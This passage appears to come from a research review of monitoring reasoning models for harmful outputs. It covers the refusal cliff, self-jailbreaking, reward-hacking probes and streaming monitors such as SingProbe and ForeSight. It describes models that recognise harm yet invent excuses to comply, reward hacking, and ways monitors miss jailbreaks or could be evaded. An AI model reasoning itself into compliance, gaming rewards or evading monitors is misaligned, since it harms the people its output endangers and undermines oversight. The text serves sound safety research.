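On harmful prompts, the refusal score in several models that did badly on safety tests rose, stayed about as high as in safer models for most of the reasoning, and then fell abruptly over the final tokens. Yin and colleagues call this fall the refusal cliff, and it was steeper in deeper layers. The models that showed it included R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, two small models that DeepSeek trained on reasoning written by its much larger R1. In the safer Phi and Qwen3-Thinking models, the score fell little or not at all, and sometimes it rose at the end.

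Yin and colleagues conclude that the weaker models recognise the harm and intend to refuse, but something suppresses the refusal at the last moment. If so, a monitor could follow nearly all the reasoning, correctly detect that the model intends to refuse, and still mispredict the answer. When they cut the reasoning short and inserted the closing tokens early, the cliff became smaller and the models refused more often, so the length of the reasoning seems to matter.

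### What a high score during reasoning means

The low score on the closing tokens is probably not an error by the probe. These tokens are nearly the same in every response, and a probe trained on ordinary text might score them low whatever the model was about to do. But all of this probe's training examples ended with these tokens, so it should be more reliable there than anywhere else. If the tokens lowered the score by themselves, they should also have lowered it in the safer models.

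The high scores before the fall are harder to trust because the probe had no training examples from the middle of the reasoning. Doda's probes, trained only on the last tokens of prompts, gave a high score somewhere in every harmless XSTest question.

The training data also confounded harm with refusal, since every refused request was harmful and every answered one was harmless. The probe could therefore have learned partly to detect harmful subjects, and a high score during the reasoning might mean only that the model was writing about a crime. Zhao and colleagues found that hidden states grouped by harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction but by refusal at the template tokens that followed. If something similar happens in reasoning models, the probe could detect harm during the reasoning and the model's decision at the end, which would look like a cliff even if the model was never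 going to refuse.

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports that, in two model families, a probe on the reasoning predicted the candidate answer the model was about to mention far more accurately than its final answer, though the final answer was easier to predict in another setting. A refusal probe might likewise respond when a model is about to write that a request is illegal, whether or not it then refuses.

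The probe predicts the answer well from the end of the reasoning, so a model that is about to comply should get a low score there. The important claim is that a refusal was likely earlier. Researchers could test this without relying on the probe's prediction by keeping the reasoning up to a point where the score is high, having the model continue from there many times, and counting the refusals.

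The labels may also have limited the probe. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, labelled R1-Distill-Llama-8B's responses to 50 harmful requests by hand and found that a search for standard phrases caught only 36% of the refusals. In the cliff study, such misses would have left refusals out of the training data rather than mislabelling them as answers, but the probe would have learned mainly from stock refusals. It might give a low score before a refusal worded differently.

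### Attention heads and a cheap repair

Yin and colleagues traced the cliff to attention heads, the separate units within a layer that each bring in information from earlier positions. For each head, they calculated what it alone added to the hidden state at the cliff, Δh, and applied the probe's weights w and constant b:

contribution = w · Δh + b

A small share of attention heads strongly suppressed refusal. Switching off 3% of heads brought the attack success rate below 10%. Switching off 10% of heads more than doubled the refusal score, but Yin and colleagues did not generate answers at that level because switching off many heads can make a model's output collapse. Milder damage could also explain part of the improvement at 3%, since a garbled answer is rarely harmful. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads would show how much of the improvement comes from such damage.

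*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) describes a similar effect in ordinary instruction-tuned models. The models refused hazardous questions when they were open-ended but answered them when they were multiple-choice. In Llama-3.1-8B, switching off the heads that select the answer letter partly restored refusal. The heads behind the cliff may likewise have another function, such as moving the model from reasoning to answering, and suppress refusal as a side effect.

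To repair the models, Yin and colleagues chose the training examples with the largest cliffs, measured as the refusal score during the reasoning minus the score at the end. They selected 700 of about 40,000 examples (1.75%) from WildJailbreak, a set of plain and disguised harmful requests. The paper's abstract gives this share as 1.7%. Its introduction gives 1.3%, which would be about 520 examples and appears to be an error.

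| Safety training | Examples | JailbreakBench, R1-8B | JailbreakBench, R1-7B | WildJailbreak, R1-8B | WildJailbreak, R1-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 32.0% | 31.2% | 19.0% | 38.0% |
| Largest cliffs | 700 | 5.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Chosen by a safety classifier | 5,616 | 4.0% | 1.5% | 6.5% | 1.8% |
| Full set | about 40,000 | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |

The 700 examples produced most of the full set's safety gain and reduced accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, slightly less. But 700 random examples might have worked as well. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) mixed just 50 randomly chosen safety examples into the original reasoning training of a similar model, and it refused more than 95% of harmful requests. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the 700 examples were added after reasoning training. Still, the success of the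 repair is only weak evidence that the cliff identifies the right examples.

### How much the reasoning decides

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied how models decide whether to refuse. They gave four models 2,446 harmful or borderline prompts, sampling five chains of thought for each prompt and five answers from each chain. A judge scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

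If the prompt determines the outcome, all 25 answers should get similar scores. If the reasoning determines it, scores should be similar among answers that share a chain of thought but may differ between chains. Yamaguchi and colleagues compared the standard deviation of all the scores for a prompt with the average standard deviation within a chain.

| Model | Prompt fixed | Prompt and reasoning fixed | Reduction |
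|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 | 38% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.045 | 0.003 | 93% |

These reductions overstate the effect, because standard deviations tend to be smaller in small samples. Suppose 24 of the 25 answers score 0 and one scores 1. The standard deviation is 0.196 for all 25 but averages 0.08 within the five groups that share a chain of thought, a reduction of 59%, even if the reasoning had nothing to do with the one different score. For prompts with evenly mixed outcomes, this artefact is only about 12%. Shuffling the answers between chains of thought would show how much reduction to expect by chance.

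The reduction for gpt-oss-20b is too large for this explanation, and the results for some individual prompts are strong evidence against it. R1-Distill-Llama-8B wrote five chains of thought for a request about identity theft, and Yamaguchi and colleagues sampled ten answers from each. Two chains led to full compliance in all ten answers, and the other three led to refusal in all ten.

To find out when the reasoning settled the outcome, they chose 32 prompts per model for which different chains led to different outcomes but each chain gave almost the same result every time. They kept the first sentence of the reasoning, then the first two, and so on, and had the model continue ten times from each point. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the outcome was usually settled early, often by the first sentence. In gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI trained to reason about its safety policies, it was settled more gradually.

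The result for R1-Distill-Llama-8B is hard to reconcile with Yin and colleagues' account of the same model. If the first few sentences determine the outcome, a chain that ends in compliance was already going to end that way while its refusal score was high. The high score would then mean that the model had detected the harm, not that it was going to refuse.

The conflict may be partly due to the choice of prompts. Yamaguchi and colleagues excluded prompts whose outcome still varied after the reasoning was complete, and the closing tokens could matter most for these. The 0.108 in the table suggests that this model has a fair number of such prompts. Applying both methods to the same chains of thought would show whether the refusal score falls when the outcome changes or long afterwards.

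### The start of the reasoning

Small differences in the first sentence can strongly affect whether a model complies. For the identity theft request, Yamaguchi and colleagues supplied different opening sentences and sampled 15 continuations from each. When the opening treated the request as a problem for the model to work out, the answers averaged 0.98 for compliance. When it described someone asking for the information, the model refused every time. The same two openings had similar effects in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with averages of 1.00 and 0.13, perhaps because both models learned from R1's reasoning. However, another opening that treated the request as a problem to work out averaged only 0.18.

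For such prompts, the second premise fails, but the third, that the rest keeps to what the opening settles, is largely correct. The prompt leaves the outcome open, and the result depends on which opening the model happens to sample. A monitor that also read the first sentence of reasoning would therefore have much better evidence than one that read only the prompt.

*First Token Matters* also places the failure at the start of the response. Yang, Yu and colleagues compared three R1 models with ordinary instruction-tuned models from the same families, using hidden-state directions associated with refusal. The refusal signal was fairly similar within each pair over the prompt, but it dropped sharply in the reasoning model at the first token it generated.

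This drop may partly reflect the word "Okay", which begins both refusals and harmful answers. R1-Distill-Llama-8B also showed a noticeable drop on harmless prompts. Kwon had the same problem with supplied openings, where the strength of the harm signal depended mostly on the words they contained.

The experiments that changed the first token are more convincing. Starting the reasoning with the word "Safety" reduced the attack success rate on StrongREJECT from 49.2% to 20.1% in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and from 37.4% to 4.5% in R1-Distill-Llama-8B. A specially trained token in the same place reduced the rates to 4.8% and 2.2%, but a token trained the same way for the front of the prompt raised them above their original levels, to 64.9% and 41.9%. The trained first token also increased R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's error rate on XSTest from 13.2% to 37.2%, so some of the safety came from refusing too often.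 These results show that the first token can change the outcome, but not that a weak refusal signal there caused the failures.

### Answers that go against the reasoning

Even a complete chain of thought doesn't always determine the answer. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues altered R1-Distill-Llama-8B's hidden states to favour compliance with 100 harmful requests that it had refused under greedy decoding.

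| Hidden states | Reasoning | Complied |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Original | 0% |
| Altered | Original | 39% |
| Altered | None | 70% |
| Altered | Rewritten under the alteration | 94% |
| Unaltered | Rewritten under the alteration | 48% |

The model complied less often with its original reasoning than with no reasoning, so the original reasoning had a protective effect. When the researchers gave the unaltered model the rewritten reasoning, which had led to compliance 94% of the time, it still refused 52% of the requests. Something other than the reasoning text, most likely the model's processing of the prompt, still favoured refusal. The prompt representation can therefore still influence the answer somewhat, even after a long chain of thought. The study covers only one model, and artificially altered reasoning may differ from what the model would produce by itself.

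### Predicting the answer from partial reasoning

If the outcome develops during the reasoning, a monitor should become more accurate as it reads more of that reasoning. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, tested this on models with no safety training after their reasoning training. They cut each chain of thought after every sentence, had the model answer from that point, and recorded whether the answer was safe. Then they trained linear probes on the hidden state at the end of each sentence.

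The measure of success was the F1 score for identifying safe answers, which were rarer than unsafe ones. With s1.1-7B, a model fine-tuned on 1,000 science and puzzle problems, the probe scored 69.1 on StrongREJECT. GPT-4.1-nano scored 52.1 using the text of the reasoning, and random guessing scored 27.0. On a sample of 60 examples, the probe also did better than GPT-4.1 and seven graduate students. Models often wrote in their chains of thought that a request was illegal and then gave a harmful answer, which misled both people and text monitors.

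The probe's F1 score rose steadily from about 50 with none of the reasoning to between 75 and 80 with all of it. Chan and colleagues estimate that reliable prediction requires about half the reasoning. The score of 50 is well above chance, so the prompt already provided much of the evidence, but a monitor that used only the prompt would have scored substantially lower than one that also used the reasoning.

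Probes trained on complete reasoning also predicted the final answer surprisingly well from earlier sentences, which suggests that the outcome often stays the same once reasoning has begun. But these F1 scores were calculated across responses to different prompts, so part of the probe's advantage could come from detecting which prompts the model tends to answer. When Guan and colleagues compared responses to the same prompt, text monitors did better than probes, though their probes used another model's hidden states.

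Timing may also vary with the task. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that can choose not to act, probed for the decision at four points in the reasoning and found that the decision formed late. It notes that a probe at the end may detect what the model has just written about its reasons rather than a reason it had before writing.

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite for decisions about whether to use a software tool. A linear probe could predict these decisions before the reasoning finished, and in some cases before its first token. Altering the hidden states along the probe's direction reversed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and test, and the reasoning that followed often justified the new choice. A chain of thought can therefore look like deliberation even when the decision had largely been set beforehand.

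### Models that recognise harm and comply anyway

Some models generate their own justification for complying with a harmful request. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, because an attacker would normally have to invent the justification. For example, when s1.1-7B was asked for ways to steal customers' credit card details, it noted that the request was a problem. It then reasoned that the user might be a security professional testing a shop's defences, and it helped.

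Yong and Bach tested reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on StrongREJECT. Attack success rates rose from below 5% before reasoning training to between 60% and 95% afterwards, although the training consisted of harmless problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming. The later rates are high partly because an answer counted as a success if it scored at least 2 on a five-point scale of harm.

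Depending on the model, 20% to 60% of the successes followed reasoning with at least one self-jailbreaking sentence. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the model had correctly stated that the request was harmful or illegal. When asked directly, the models classified 95% to 99% of the requests as unsafe. A score for whether the request was harmful would therefore have caught most of these failures, unless it assumed that the model would act on its own judgement of harm.

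GPT-5 identified the self-jailbreaking sentences. On 250 examples that the researchers labelled by hand, its precision was 93.9% and its recall 93.0% in detecting whether the reasoning contained any, so its errors can't account for most of the cases.

A sentence that comes before a harmful answer may not have caused it. To test this, Yong and Bach had s1.1-7B rewrite each self-jailbreaking sentence until the excuse was gone, and kept everything before it the same. Across 102 cases, the original sentences raised an internal measure of compliance by 3.1 on average and lowered a measure of perceived harm by 2.9. The rewritten sentences changed compliance by −0.2 and perceived harm by 0.1. This is good evidence that the excuses affected the model's internal state. Generating answers from both versions would have shown more directly how many refusals the excuses prevented.

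In the version of the model with added safety training, about 37% of safe responses still contained self-jailbreaking in the reasoning, but the model refused anyway. This suggests that an excuse alone isn't enough to make the model comply. A monitor that raised an alarm at every self-jailbreaking sentence would have flagged all of these refusals.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports a related failure in DeepSeek-R1. Researchers instructed the model to leave an ethical concern out of its answer. R1 followed the instruction in all 100 cases, and in 83 of them it had raised the concern in its reasoning. This is not self-jailbreaking, because R1 was obeying an explicit instruction, but it shows how often a concern can appear in the reasoning and have no effect on the answer.

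### Newer models and earlier decisions

Most of this evidence comes from small open models whose developers added reasoning without adding much safety training. Newer models may behave differently. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* compared refusals with reasoning on and off in Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 and two Qwen3 models, and found that the overall rate of non-compliance changed by at most 1.5 percentage points.

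Reasoning therefore doesn't have to make a model less safe. But outcomes on individual prompts can change with reasoning even when the average stays stable, because lost refusals and new ones can cancel out. The average also doesn't show when each outcome became fixed. Sampling several chains of thought per prompt, as Yamaguchi and colleagues did, would show both for these models, but outside researchers usually can't see or edit the full reasoning of commercial models.

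Developers can also train a model to decide whether to refuse before it reasons. In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the R1 models were much safer with reasoning switched off. They trained a small classifier to imitate the refusals of a safer model, such as the same model without reasoning. They then fine-tuned the reasoning model so that its hidden states over the prompt predicted the classifier's output, and trained it to refuse harmful requests straight away.

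Across six models, the attack success rate on StrongREJECT fell from 26–67% to 3–7%. This training should also make prompt scores more useful, because it moves the decision to the position that a prompt monitor measures. Whether the second premise is true may therefore differ between reasoning models built from the same base, depending on how their developers trained them.

### Reward hacking during generation

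A model can also fail during generation without helping anyone do harm. In reward hacking, it satisfies the test used to grade its work without doing the task properly, for instance by filling an essay with keywords that raise its score. The request may be harmless, so a classifier that checks for harmful prompts can miss the failure.

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) looked for signs of reward hacking in the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon3-7B. They fine-tuned one version of each model on examples of reward hacking and another on ordinary instructions. They used a sparse autoencoder to re-express each hidden state as a small number of active features, then trained linear classifiers on those features to distinguish the two versions. The classifiers gave each newly generated token a probability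 of reward hacking.

Wilhelm and colleagues also trained versions on mixtures containing 5% to 90% reward-hacking examples, which the classifiers had not seen. When these versions and the fully reward-hacking one answered directly, the monitor had F1 scores of 0.76 to 0.96 against GPT-4o's judgements of the answers.

The timing of the signal during reasoning depended on the model. In Llama, the score started high and then declined. In Qwen, it rose towards the end. In Falcon, it rose late when 5% or 10% of the training data was reward hacking, and was steadier at higher percentages. These patterns held for chains of thought of 64 to 512 tokens, so a monitor that read only the first part of the reasoning would work better on Llama than on Qwen.

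Reasoning before answering raised the average score of Llama and Falcon versions trained with 5% or 10% reward-hacking data, but had a weaker or opposite effect on the equivalent Qwen versions. Versions trained only on ordinary instructions scored low with or without reasoning.

It is less clear that the reward hacking itself developed at the points where the score rose. When the probe was trained, every token from the reward-hacking version was labeled as hacking, even where the model was doing nothing wrong. A high score may therefore show only that the hidden state resembles those of a model fine-tuned to hack. Fine-tuning also changes the hidden states over the prompt, so a probe might have distinguished the versions before either began its response. A stricter test would sample one partly affected version many times on the same prompt and check whether the score separates the responses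 that cheat from those that do the task.

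## Monitoring a response while it is being written

A streaming monitor can use evidence that no prompt score has, because it reads the response too. How much this helps depends on when the outcome becomes settled. Let I₁, I₂ and so on be Young's harm information again, this time averaged over many prompts. The variance of the risk after t tokens is then

Var(rₜ) = Var(r₀) + I₁ + I₂ + … + Iₜ

A perfect prompt score accounts for only the first term, and each token a monitor waits for adds another term. Waiting longer gains little if most of the information about harm comes at the first token. If the information is spread throughout the response, even a perfect monitor will make mistakes early on. Researchers have mostly studied where this information appears indirectly, by testing how well real monitors perform after a given amount of text.

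### One token into the response

ForeSight, the system by Wang and colleagues, uses the hidden states right after the first response token to predict whether the finished response will be harmful. It works in four steps:

1. A linear classifier in each layer learns to predict harm, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights towards zero.
2. ForeSight keeps the entries of the hidden state with the largest weights, until they make up 35% of the total.
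3. It groups entries that rise and fall together and replaces each group with its average.
4. A small neural network combines the averages from all layers into one prediction.

On one benchmark with Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced 92,160 numbers to 648 and raised the F1 score from 73.5 to 78.5. Across five benchmarks, the average F1 was 73.1 for Llama-3.1-8B and 76.7 for Qwen3-8B. Each score is the mean of the F1 for harmful responses and the F1 for safe ones, so a monitor that never flags a response gets just under 50 when harmful responses are rare.

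ForeSight had the highest published F1 in nine of ten comparisons, but its lead over Latent Guard is smaller than it looks. Latent Guard's accuracy and F1 scores are consistent only if its F1 covers harmful responses alone, which makes Latent Guard look much worse when harmful responses are rare. Its average F1 on Qwen3-8B rises from 48.5 to about 72 when calculated the same way as ForeSight's. Some of the test sets were also tiny. The scores for Qwen3-8B on the HarmEval benchmark imply a test set of 94 responses, only one of them harmful. ForeSight caught it and raised one false alarm, for an F1 of 83, while a classifier that flagged nothing scored 50.

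Wang and colleagues didn't train the same system on the prompt representation, so their results don't show how much the first token adds. They gave text classifiers only the prompt, but those classifiers don't read hidden states, and most had no training on these labels. They also applied the finished ForeSight classifier to the hidden state at the end of the prompt, where it was less accurate. That could be because hidden states differ between positions, even if the prompt contained just as much information.

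Many of ForeSight's false alarms came when a sensitive request got a safe reply, which suggests that it still relies partly on the prompt. When Wang and colleagues kept the first token fixed and moved the hidden state away from ForeSight's risk direction, the share of harmful responses fell only modestly, from 79.3% to 70.0%. A random change reduced it to 74.4%, so about half of the drop may have been due to general disruption.

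### Risk in text that is still safe

SingProbe, the monitor from Ant Group, updates its risk score at every token, using hidden states from three layers of the model that is writing. Its developers had labels for whole responses but not for individual tokens. If they had treated every token of a harmful response as harmful, the monitor would have learned to flag harmless openings. They therefore weighted each token by its current predicted risk, pₜ:

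weight of token t = exp(βpₜ ÷ c) ÷ sum of exp(βpₛ ÷ c) over all tokens s

Here c is a constant that controls how sharply the weights differ. At the start of training, β is near 0 and all tokens count about equally. As the predictions spread out, β rises towards 1. Training then concentrates on the tokens that look most dangerous in harmful responses, and on pushing down the highest false scores in safe ones.

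The *SingProbe Technical Report* tests whether the score can warn of harm that hasn't appeared yet. The researchers collected 500 pairs, each with a query and the safe beginning of a response. They recorded the score at the last safe token, sampled eight continuations from each pair, and had a separate model judge their safety. About 2% of continuations were unsafe in the lowest-scoring group and 43% in the highest, compared with 12% overall.

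The text was still safe, so SingProbe's scores didn't reflect harm already in the response, but they could have reflected how dangerous the query was. The researchers built 350 of the pairs from unsafe examples and 150 from safe ones, so a score based only on the query might produce the same pattern. A stricter test would compare several safe beginnings of responses to the same query, because a score based only on the query would be the same for all of them.

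In a second experiment, the researchers chose 16 pairs for which three to five of the eight continuations had been unsafe. They sampled 24 different 64-token extensions of each pair, scored each extension at its end, and sampled eight continuations from that point.

| Extensions removed | Unsafe continuations among the rest |
|---|---|
| Any share, chosen at random | about 76% |
| The 50% with the highest scores | 53% |
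| The 90% with the highest scores | about 22% |

Removing half of the extensions by score worked as well as removing the half with the highest measured risk. The removed half must have led to harm about 99% of the time (2 × 76 − 53), so many extensions had nearly settled the outcome within 64 tokens. The researchers don't report checking whether those 64 tokens were safe, so SingProbe may have been detecting harm that was already there.

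The 76% is also higher than it should be. The starting points had unsafe rates of 38% to 63%, and sampling another 64 tokens shouldn't change the average risk. This may be because the researchers used only distinct extensions. If many of the duplicates they left out were stock refusals, the remaining set would be riskier than ordinary samples.

*AERIC* (2026) describes a much smaller monitor, with 387 trained parameters, built specifically to forecast harm. It combines three estimates at each token:

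score = f − αs + βd

Here f indicates whether harmful text is about to begin, s indicates whether the response is supportive or cautious, and d measures how far the hidden state has moved from the prompt's hidden state in an unsafe direction. The constants α and β set the relative weights of these terms.

AERIC had an AUROC of 0.71 on DiaSafety, a set of conversations in which harm depends on context, compared with 0.68 for a streaming version of Qwen3Guard. On a set of harmful advice, the figures were 0.86 and 0.82. The confidence intervals overlap. The scores also come from the end of each response, so they don't measure how well either system forecasts harm.

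Another test measured how early the monitors raised an alarm. With Qwen3-8B writing the responses, AERIC raised an alarm within 64 tokens for 64% of harmful requests from HarmBench, compared with 11% for Qwen3Guard. But 89% of AERIC's alarms came in the first eight tokens, and the test counted every alarm as a success, even if the model was refusing. AERIC may therefore have been recognising harmful requests more than forecasting harmful answers.

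### Probes and text monitors on the same responses

Guan and colleagues compared probes with text monitors on responses that Qwen2.5-32B wrote under two jailbreaks. The probes read that model's hidden states. The streaming test included 346 harmful responses and 172 safe ones, and each monitor produced a score every 32 characters. The "rolling" probe averages its scores over each 16-token window and uses the highest average.

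| Monitor | Harmful responses caught | Median position of first alarm | Safe responses with an alarm | AUROC on finished responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (text) | 94.8% | 3.4% | 5.8% | 0.996 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B (text) | 57.5% | 15.8% | 16.3% | 0.995 |
| Rolling probe | 91.3% | 14.3% | 1.7% | 0.971 |
| Probe on the average of all tokens | 90.8% | 29.1% | 8.1% | 0.982 |
| Probe with learned token weights | 82.4% | 15.4% | 4.7% | 0.965 |
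| Probe on the latest token | 61.8% | 25.7% | 14.5% | 0.972 |

Qwen3Guard caught a larger share of the harmful responses than any other monitor, and caught them earliest. In a 400-token response, its median alarm would come at about token 14, compared with about token 57 for the rolling probe. The rolling probe raised fewer false alarms, but the counts are small, at about 3 safe responses compared with about 10 for Qwen3Guard. Guan and colleagues also set the thresholds using just 28 safe responses, so the false alarm rates could easily change with a different sample.

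The two text monitors were almost equally good at judging finished responses, but one caught 94.8% of harmful responses while they were being written and the other only 57.5%. So a monitor's accuracy on finished text poorly predicts its accuracy on partial text.

The probe's main advantage is that it needs far less computation than Qwen3Guard. Guan and colleagues estimate that the rolling probe needs 4.5 million arithmetic operations per exchange and Qwen3Guard 3.4 trillion, about 750,000 times as many. Even so, Qwen3Guard would add only about 12% to the computation of a 32-billion-parameter model, which needs about 28 trillion operations to process an exchange of that length by the same kind of estimate.

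The delay can be much larger in practice, especially with a smaller model. *AERIC* reports that on Qwen3-8B, Qwen3Guard increased response time by 79.4% and AERIC by 2.3%. Probes add so little delay only when they read the hidden states of the model writing the response. If a second model has to process the text first, most of the time saving disappears.

### Why checking at every token raises false alarms

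A streaming monitor flags a response if even one score crosses the threshold. Suppose the monitor checks every token, and each check of a safe response has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others. Over 500 tokens, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. To keep that chance to 1%, the rate per check would have to be about 0.002%. Scores at neighbouring tokens are usually similar, so repeated checks raise the false alarm rate by less than this calculation suggests, but the increase can still be large.

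Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, measured how often classifiers trained on complete responses wrongly flag harmless ones. A classifier based on Qwen2.5-7B wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless responses when it read them whole, but 36.8% when it judged the text so far at every token. For a 1.5-billion-parameter version, the rate rose from 1.9% to 20.8%. The researchers attribute the increase to the mismatch between training on complete responses and judging unfinished ones.

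The 7B classifier may also have been reacting to the subject of the request. In the full dataset, 37.5% of harmless responses and 98.8% of harmful ones were replies to harmful prompts. A classifier that flagged every response to a harmful prompt would therefore have a false positive rate of 37.5% and a recall of 98.8%, close to the 7B classifier's 36.8% and 98.4%. The match could be a coincidence, but early in a response a classifier has little information besides the subject.

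One remedy is to stop the response only after several tokens have crossed the threshold. As Li, Sheng and colleagues raised the required number from one to ten, precision rose from about 0.84 to 0.98, while recall fell from about 0.99 to 0.91.

Another remedy is to smooth the scores. AERIC gives the newest score a weight of 0.3 and the previous smoothed score a weight of 0.7. If errors at different tokens were independent, this would reduce the standard deviation of the error by 58%, and a 16-token average would reduce it by 75%. But smoothing also adds a delay. When risk rises suddenly, AERIC's smoothed score takes four tokens to reflect 76% of the rise.

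Developers can also set the threshold using the highest score in each safe response, as Guan and colleagues did. This directly controls the false alarm rate per response, however correlated the tokens are, as long as those safe responses resemble the ones produced in use.

### Foresight or a reaction to keywords

Li, Sheng and colleagues trained their own monitor, the Streaming Content Monitor, to judge unfinished text. A language model first marked the harmful sentences in each response. The researchers then labelled every noun, verb and adjective in those sentences as harmful, and all other words as harmless. During training, the monitor predicts two things: whether each token is harmful and whether the whole response is. An extra penalty applies when these disagree:

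penalty = −ln(1 − w + w × m)

Here w is the predicted probability that the whole response is harmful, and m is the highest predicted probability of harm for any single token. The penalty is large when w is high and m is low.

The 7B version had an average F1 of 97.5 across harmful and harmless responses, compared with 92.8 for a classifier of the same size that read the whole response. The smaller versions performed about as well as full-response classifiers of their size. On average, the monitor stopped harmful responses after 18% of their tokens.

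The monitor could have reached this early result just by recognising harmful words already written, without predicting any harm. Harmful responses in the dataset averaged about 416 words. A third of those words were labelled harmful, and they were spread roughly evenly throughout, so the first 18% of a typical response would contain about 25 harmful words.

*NExT-Guard* reports that some trained monitors raise alarms before the harm begins. In 300 responses where annotators had marked the first unsafe token, the Streaming Content Monitor and Qwen3Guard raised more of their alarms near the start than the marked positions justified. The paper attributes these early alarms to keywords.

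The alternative that it proposes, also called NExT-Guard, needs no token labels. It uses a sparse autoencoder to divide the hidden states of an existing safety classifier into separate features. For each feature, it calculates

(average in unsafe examples − average in safe examples) ÷ (sum of the two standard deviations)

It then keeps the features with the highest values, typically 32 of them, and uses their weighted sum as the risk score. The timing of its alarms was closer to the human annotations.

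This comparison is limited to responses in which the unsafe part was easy to locate. It also compares the overall distribution of alarms with the overall distribution of harm onsets, so it doesn't show whether each alarm came at the right point in its own response. Suppose harm begins 20% of the way through one response and 80% of the way through another. A monitor that raised its alarm at 80% in the first and 20% in the second would match the distribution perfectly, even though each alarm was off by 60% of the response's length.

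An alarm before the harm onset isn't necessarily a mistake either. If the response was already almost certain to become harmful, stopping it early was correct. A test could distinguish foresight from a reaction to keywords in three steps:

1. Keep the response up to the alarm and have the same model continue it many times. If most continuations are safe, the alarm was premature.
2. Do the same with other responses to the same prompt that are still safe at that length. A monitor with foresight should give higher scores to those with more unsafe continuations.
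3. Put the same alarming words into text that leads to safe continuations, such as a refusal that names the crime. If the score stays high, the monitor is probably reacting to the words.

SingProbe's test on 500 pairs came close to the first step, but it didn't compare responses to the same prompt. That matters because a monitor can raise an alarm based on the prompt alone. Guan and colleagues' fine-tuned text monitor did this for 62% of harmful responses from Qwen2.5-1.5B, before it had seen any response text. It also flagged 26% of safe responses.

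Benchmarks can also reward or penalise early warnings through their token labels. SingStreamBench, which SingProbe's developers created, labels all text before the harm onset as safe, so a correct early warning counts against a monitor. AERIC's training labels instead mark the tokens just before the onset as dangerous.

On the 210 manually checked examples in SingStreamBench, Ant Group's version of Kelp had an AUROC of 0.994 for identifying harmful responses and 0.909 for identifying harmful tokens. SingProbe scored 0.992 and 0.960. Kelp was therefore about as good as SingProbe at identifying harmful responses but less accurate at locating the harm within them. The benchmark can't show whether some of Kelp's high scores early in a response were justified.

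Even a monitor that can predict harm may cause many unnecessary stops. If a service stopped every response in SingProbe's highest-scoring group, 57% of the continuations it prevented would have been safe. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to allow a harmful response than to stop a safe one. If it is nine times as bad, the service should stop when the risk of harm exceeds 10%. If the two are equally bad, it should wait until the risk exceeds 50%.

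### What the monitors still miss

Reasoning models are harder to monitor. When Guan and colleagues ran the streaming test on responses from a Qwen3-4B reasoning model, Qwen3Guard caught 59.9% of harmful responses and the rolling probe caught 58.7%. The probe again used another model's hidden states. Qwen3Guard read only the prompt and the visible answer, not the reasoning.

Wang and colleagues found that ForeSight also missed harmful responses that contained warnings or hedging, and harmful responses to jailbreaks that framed the request as role play or a hypothetical. These responses are particularly hard to detect after one token, because a harmless response could begin the same way.

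Only an expert can recognize some kinds of harm. Ant Group built a medical version of SingProbe to detect errors such as wrong doses and unsafe drug recommendations. It caught 51.7% of harmful responses when false alarms were limited to 10% of acceptable ones, and 12% when they were limited to 1%. In 55% of the harmful responses where the start of the error could be located, the first alarm came at or before that point. This is better evidence about timing than a comparison of distributions, because it matches each alarm to the error in the same response.

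The medical system responds to an alarm by lowering the scores of tokens favoured by a version of the model trained to make medical errors. This turned 12.6% of erroneous responses into safe ones and another 12.5% into uncertain ones. It also made 1.8% of previously safe responses erroneous or uncertain. Limiting the correction to 64 tokens kept most of the benefit.

A simpler method is to replace a flagged response with a refusal. Guan and colleagues tested this with the rolling probe on a Qwen2.5-14B model that had lost much of its safety training during harmless fine-tuning. The average jailbreak success rate fell from 50.0% to 4.2%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 10.8% to 12.4%. The system judged each response only after it was complete, so the test doesn't show how well stopping partway would work. The attackers also didn't adapt their prompts to avoid the monitor, and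 an attacker who knew about it could probably succeed more often.

### Monitors built for deployed models

Some companies have built monitors that read their own models' hidden states. The *SingProbe Technical Report* names Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ and Alibaba's Kelp as examples. Ant Group reproduced both monitors' training methods on its Ling-3.0-flash model, using the same data and monitor design as SingProbe. Across three benchmarks, the average AUROC for identifying harmful tokens was 0.948 for both Anthropic's and SingProbe's methods and 0.919 for Kelp's. These figures compare training methods and are weak evidence of how well the companies' own monitors work on real traffic.

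In Ant Group's test closest to real use, SingProbe monitored responses as Ling-3.0-flash wrote them. SingProbe's average F1 across three benchmarks was 0.65, compared with 0.86 on existing responses from the same benchmarks. Few of Ling-3.0-flash's responses were unsafe, which makes a high F1 harder to achieve. The reference labels were also uncertain, because they came from a majority vote of three other automated judges.

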